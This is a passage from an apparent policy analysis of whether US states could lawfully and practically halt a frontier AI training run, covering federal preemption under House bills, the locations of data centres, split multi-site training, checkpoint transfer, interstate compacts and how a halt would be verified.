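| Ban on all training above 10^26 operations | Preempted: clear (Bullock's test) | Outside section 9, but may conflict with section 8: arguable | Unknown | Unknown |
| Licence to train, based on safety | Preempted: clear | Probably preempted: arguable | Unknown | Unknown |
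| Example statute | Preempted: clear | Probably survives unless the Secretary has allowed the run: arguable | Unknown | Unknown |
| Duty to disclose catastrophic risks found in training | Preempted: clear (Bullock) | Preempted: clear | Unknown | Unknown |
| Public nuisance suit to stop a run | Survives: clear | Probably survives unless the Secretary has allowed the run: arguable | Unknown | Unknown |

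Under the July text, a general ban on training is at greater risk of preemption than the example statute. The FRONTIER Act's test for a developer's safeguards would be whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A state that banned every large training run would reject that comparison in advance, while an attorney general who halted one run could argue that the case was exceptional.

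For a state that mainly wants information, the ranking of the two House texts reverses on one point. California's law on training-data summaries would probably be preempted under the June draft but survive under the FRONTIER Act, which preempts training disclosure requirements only if they relate to catastrophic risk.

### Why the sponsors want federal rules, and what critics say

Obernolte and Trahan have both argued for a single national framework. When they introduced the FRONTIER Act, Obernolte said it would protect Americans from catastrophic risk and give developers clear rules (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). The sponsors also wanted to avoid differing state regulations. Trahan had previously supported stronger oversight of AI, and Bullock reports that she agreed to preemption after Anthropic announced the hacking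 abilities of its Mythos model in April.

The strongest argument for a federal system is that the federal government has far more capacity than the states to run one. The June draft would have authorised $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the federal office that tests AI models, compared with about $15 million now. Bullock thinks the federal government will probably be responsible for any serious intervention in frontier AI and should start building expertise early.

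The Trump administration had no settled procedure to follow on June 12, when it used export controls to make Anthropic cut off foreign nationals' access to its Fable 5 model. Bullock argues that officials had to improvise with powers designed for something else, that they gave the company no due process, and that Congress should pass a law so that they don't have to improvise again.

Bullock nevertheless concluded that the June draft would do more harm than good as written. He worried less about existing state laws than about the stronger ones states might pass from 2027 to 2029, as the risks became harder to deny. He feared that Congress would block those laws and might then leave its own modest rules unchanged. A state halt to training is the kind of law he had in mind, since few legislatures would have considered one in 2025. He would accept a narrower exchange, in which federal rules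 on transparency, audits and incidents replaced only the state rules on those subjects.

Section 9 of the FRONTIER Act comes close to that exchange, and section 8 adds a federal power that the June draft apparently lacked. AI safety organisations as well as industry endorsed the bill, according to *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026). House Democrats' AI commission had dismissed the earlier draft as not meeting "the enormity of the moment".

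People who want broad preemption could make the opposite complaint, because the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate training in ways the sponsors did not list, including by stopping it. Section 9 would not create a uniform national policy on whether training may proceed, so a developer could face one set of disclosure rules and still not know which of the 50 state attorneys general might halt its next model.

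### After the November elections

Democrats won both houses of Congress on November 3, 2026, and will take control in January. The FRONTIER Act will expire then unless Congress passes it in the last weeks of the session, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. In September, ten members from both parties, including Trahan, Beyer, Jacobs and Obernolte, urged House leaders to move quickly on AI, calling the recent incidents "warning shots".

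The new majority will probably be more interested in AI safety and less willing to preempt state laws. *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), by the law firm WilmerHale, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), in the AI policy publication Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. It also found little sign that AI had decided votes outside some local contests, so members cannot claim that voters chose between state and federal control. Casar has said he wants the next Congress to prioritise a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI.

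President Trump can still veto whatever Congress passes, and overriding a veto would take two-thirds of each chamber. His administration has asked for a complete ban on state regulation of AI development, so a floor like the one Jacobs proposes would give him almost nothing he wants on preemption. A bar like section 121 would be hard to get through a Democratic House. Andy Jung of TechFreedom, a technology policy group, argued before the elections that preemption would need a compromise between the parties (Jung (2026), in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*).

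State legislatures that meet in January will therefore write their laws without knowing which federal model they will face. They can prepare for something like the FRONTIER Act by keeping a stop order separate from any disclosure or audit duty, and by allowing the attorney general to use it with evidence from an ordinary subpoena. If Congress then preempted state transparency rules, a court could strike down the disclosure duty and leave the stop order in place.

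## Whether a halt in one state would stop the training

A valid stop order that covers only the chips in one state would probably delay a large training run by days or weeks without ending it. The developer could continue in another state from a saved copy of the partly trained model. California could exercise authority over most leading developers because their head offices are there, but the largest training sites are elsewhere.

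### Where the companies and the chips are

Epoch AI, a research group, estimates the size of AI data centres from satellite images, permits and company statements. The table lists the five largest in its database in late November 2026, measured by the power their computing equipment can draw. The last column gives the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match each site's computing capacity.

| Developer | Head office | Site | Power | H100 equivalents |
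|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX (xAI) | Starbase, Texas | Memphis, Tennessee | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
| Anthropic | San Francisco, California | New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| OpenAI | San Francisco, California | Abilene, Texas | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Meta | Menlo Park, California | New Albany, Ohio | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Microsoft | Redmond, Washington | Fayetteville, Georgia | 636 MW | 769,000 |

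None of the five is in California, New York or Illinois, the states with frontier AI acts. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites that Epoch tracks, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. The gap may widen, since The Energy Mag's *Mapping Out America’s AI Data Center Boom* (2026) counted 336 planned data centres of all kinds in Texas and 21 in California, and concluded that developers now choose sites more for power supply than for closeness to users.

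The figures are approximate. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says that about a fifth of its power estimates are probably wrong by a factor of more than 1.4, and that one site may run many jobs at once. Even so, if a California order covered only equipment in the state, there might be no frontier run for it to stop. A Texas order would have to come very quickly, because Abilene could perform 10^26 operations in just under three days at 40 per cent of peak speed.

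### A run split between Georgia and Wisconsin

Microsoft has linked its Georgia site to another in Wisconsin so that the two can train a single model together. According to Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta*, limits on land and power made it necessary to spread the work. Epoch thinks OpenAI probably uses both sites.

When a training run is split across sites, each site has a full copy of the model and processes part of every batch of data. The sites then exchange their proposed changes to the parameters and apply the same update to every copy. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* calculates that a fibre-optic network joining 23 sites over 4,800 kilometres would lengthen a very large run by at most 5 per cent.

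Georgia's site has the computing capacity of 769,000 H100s, and Epoch AI's *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* estimates 446,000 for the other. Georgia therefore has about 63 per cent of the total. Suppose a developer plans a 29-day run using both sites fully, and one state orders a halt after day 10. Wisconsin's chips would stall at first, waiting for Georgia's results, but engineers could restart them from the local copy. Ignoring the time that takes, the run would finish as follows:

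| After day 10 | Run finishes | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Georgia halts its site for good; Wisconsin continues | Day 62 | 33 days |
| Georgia halts its site for 30 days; Wisconsin continues | Day 48 | 19 days |
| Wisconsin halts its site for good; Georgia continues | Day 40 | 11 days |
| Georgia halts its site for good; Wisconsin continues for a week, then the whole run moves to Abilene | Day 37 | 8 days |

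A delay of 33 days could give a judge, another state or the federal government time to act, but eight days might not be enough. The last row also assumes that the developer can clear Abilene of other work, which could slow service for paying customers.

The example statute correctly counts all the operations in a split run. If it counted only those performed in Georgia, a developer could stay under the threshold by moving part of the work out of the state.

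### What would have to move

The model itself is easy to move. To resume training, a developer needs the parameters and some running averages that the training software keeps. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) describes saved copies that take about 12 bytes per parameter and let training resume on a different arrangement of chips. *TierCheck* (2026) uses 14 bytes. At 14 bytes per parameter, a model with 5 trillion parameters needs 70 terabytes, which would take about 16 hours to send over a 10-gigabit business connection and 23 minutes over a 400-gigabit one.

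Training text is similar in size. Thirty trillion tokens, or word fragments, take about 120 terabytes at four bytes each, and a large developer probably has a second copy already. Georgia could order the developer not to move the saved model, but if the training run is split between Georgia and Wisconsin, the data center in Wisconsin has an identical copy.

Finding enough free chips is much harder. *How Elon grew to love Anthropic* (Axios, 2026) describes Anthropic as having a severe compute deficit in spring 2026. Anthropic then rented all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 in Memphis, which has more than 220,000 chips, and expected to have them within the month. That was quick for a deal of this size, but many training runs could not be delayed that long. The chips also have to work together. *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) reports that SpaceX ran into network delays and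 mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to its other data centres.

By late November the chip market had changed. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden oversupply, and Parekh (2026), in *AI*, wrote that Anthropic was returning chips while SpaceX cut its rents. A state's power to delay a training run therefore depends partly on how many chips are available to rent at the time. A developer that finds none cannot quickly build its own data center, because the sites Epoch has tracked took between 1 and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt.

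### Reaching the company through its offices and customers

An injunction against the company itself could forbid it to resume training from a saved copy on chips in another state, such as Texas. Such an order is probably the only way one state could stop a run completely, if the Constitution allows the order to reach conduct in other states.

California could try a narrower order covering only the work staff do in the state. Bullock notes that most employees of the relevant frontier companies live there, and an order about their work would be easier to defend than one about chips in Texas. But it might not stop the training. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model in 2024, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, and software handled all but three without significant manual intervention. A run could continue for some time without its Californian engineers, and the developer could give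 their work to staff in Seattle or London.

A state where a company is incorporated may also have some influence. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, agreed not to oppose OpenAI's restructuring after it accepted several conditions. One preserved a safety committee that can halt a model's release. The condition covers releases rather than training and leaves the decision to the committee, but it shows that a state can obtain a promise from a company that needs its approval.

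A ban on sales gives a state less control over a training run in progress. California has about 12 per cent of the US population, so a ban on selling the finished model there would hurt the developer, but it might accept the loss to avoid falling behind a rival. A ban on using the model in California would hurt it more, because its own engineers could not work with the model at their offices there.

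### Have developers left because of state AI law?

OpenAI warned in August 2024 that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of California. Senator Wiener replied that leaving would not exempt a company from the bill, which applied to developers doing business in the state wherever they were based. The bill was vetoed, so OpenAI's warning was never tested.

Other cases had different causes. In July 2024 Elon Musk announced that SpaceX would move its headquarters from California to Texas, citing a state law about schools and pupils' gender identity. He supported SB 1047 the following month. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California if regulators blocked the company's restructuring. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave.

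No leading developer is publicly known to have left California because of SB 53. That is weak evidence about how developers would respond to a stop order, since SB 53 costs a large developer very little. A costly halt would probably affect future sites more than existing ones, because owners can't move the buildings. The Abilene data center cost an estimated $31 billion, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*.

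### Several states acting together

If Georgia and Wisconsin had matching statutes and both found the run dangerous, it would stop at both sites. Covering more of the industry would take many more states. The five largest sites are in five different states, and Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists seven locations for that one project, in Texas, New Mexico, Wisconsin, Michigan and Ohio. A state that wants data centres also has a reason not to join, because it could attract developers leaving the states that do.

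A legislature could save time by letting its attorney general rely on evidence another state has collected. Each attorney general should still make a separate finding, because a court might object to one state handing the decision to another.

Coordinated suits like those that eight attorneys general filed against OpenAI in October could give the states several chances to win an injunction against a training run. But courts outside a company's home state can usually hear only claims against it that are connected to their own state, so a judge in Iowa might limit an order to harms in Iowa. California would still be the most useful plaintiff against a company based there.

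States could also sign an interstate compact, a formal agreement that binds its members. Tech Policy Press' *States Are the Stewards of the People's Trust in AI* argues that compacts and joint action by governors can create national policy in practice. The Constitution requires Congress to consent to compacts, but the Supreme Court has applied this requirement only to agreements that increase state power at the expense of federal supremacy. In *U.S. Steel v. Multistate Tax Commission* (1978), it upheld a joint tax-auditing body that Congress had not approved, because member states gained no new powers, could reject its rules and were free to leave.

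An agreement to share evidence and technical staff would very probably pass that test. A commission that could halt training in every member state would be much more doubtful without Congress's consent. Congress has consented to a strong commission before. Four states and the federal government created the Delaware River Basin Commission in 1961, and in 2021 it banned high-volume fracking throughout the basin.

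Consent would also help in court. Under *Cuyler v. Adams* (1981), it can turn a compact into federal law, which would largely remove the objection that the states were burdening interstate commerce. But the president could veto the consent, and negotiations can take years, so states would need to finish the compact long before they needed to stop a dangerous run.

### Finding a run and checking that it has stopped

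None of the three frontier acts requires a developer to tell the state when a training run begins. Officials can find data centers from permits and satellite images, as Epoch does, but these do not show what the chips are being used for. Companies sometimes disclose this themselves, as SpaceX did in May when it stated in its share prospectus that Grok 5 was training at Colossus 2 (quoted in Willison 2026). For most runs, an attorney general would need an employee or a subpoena to find out.

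Splitting a training run among sites does not necessarily hide it. In Epoch's 23-site example, neighbouring sites exchange 30 times as much data as a major transatlantic cable can carry. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* expects that governments will still be able to track who is training frontier models, but warns that the shift to reinforcement learning could make this harder, because that kind of training is easier to divide among sites.

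Judging the danger takes people who can read test results and question the developer's engineers. The state emergency agencies in California and Illinois have other main jobs, and the new office in New York's Department of Financial Services is just starting. A state could hire outside evaluators such as METR, but it would need the contract in place beforehand. The Cambridge residents who reviewed genetic research took about four months, and a fast training run would finish well before that.

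How a state could check that a run has stopped depends on what the order allows. If the chips must sit idle, the electricity meter would show fairly clearly whether they are. If the developer may use them to serve customers, the site could draw almost as much power as before, and the state would need software logs or an inspector with access to the system. Letting the chips do other work makes a halt less vulnerable to a takings claim, but it also makes cheating much easier.

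### Do states have the expertise?

Bullock believes states lack the expertise and resources for serious intervention, and that only the federal government can realistically be trusted, constitutionally and practically, with complex national security projects. He thinks the need could arise within ten years, possibly within two.

His argument is convincing for a permanent system of audits and technical standards, which federal agencies have decades of experience writing. It is less so for a single emergency halt, where an attorney general has to persuade a judge with evidence about one run. Money is also a smaller obstacle than it seems, since the federal office that tests AI models has an annual budget equal to roughly 0.005 per cent of California's spending. California would have more trouble getting classified intelligence about what a rival country could do with a stolen model, or about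 the military disadvantage a delay would cause.

The states' best reply is their record, described by Kohler, of legislating on new technologies before Congress does. Hung draws on telecommunications, self-driving cars and data privacy to argue against barring the states from legislating on AI. Bullock himself calls the three frontier acts an important foundation and notes that the June federal draft takes some of its transparency rules almost word for word from SB 53.

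That record on frontier AI is about disclosure, though, and the emergency power in the FRONTIER Act goes well beyond anything a state has passed. If Congress adopts that power and the Commerce Secretary is willing to use it, a federal order would apply to every site at once and make most of the problems with moving chips irrelevant.

A small technical staff would be useful to a state in either case. Without a federal law, the staff would help the attorney general decide whether to seek a halt. Under the FRONTIER Act, they could read the federal incident reports and press the Secretary to act.
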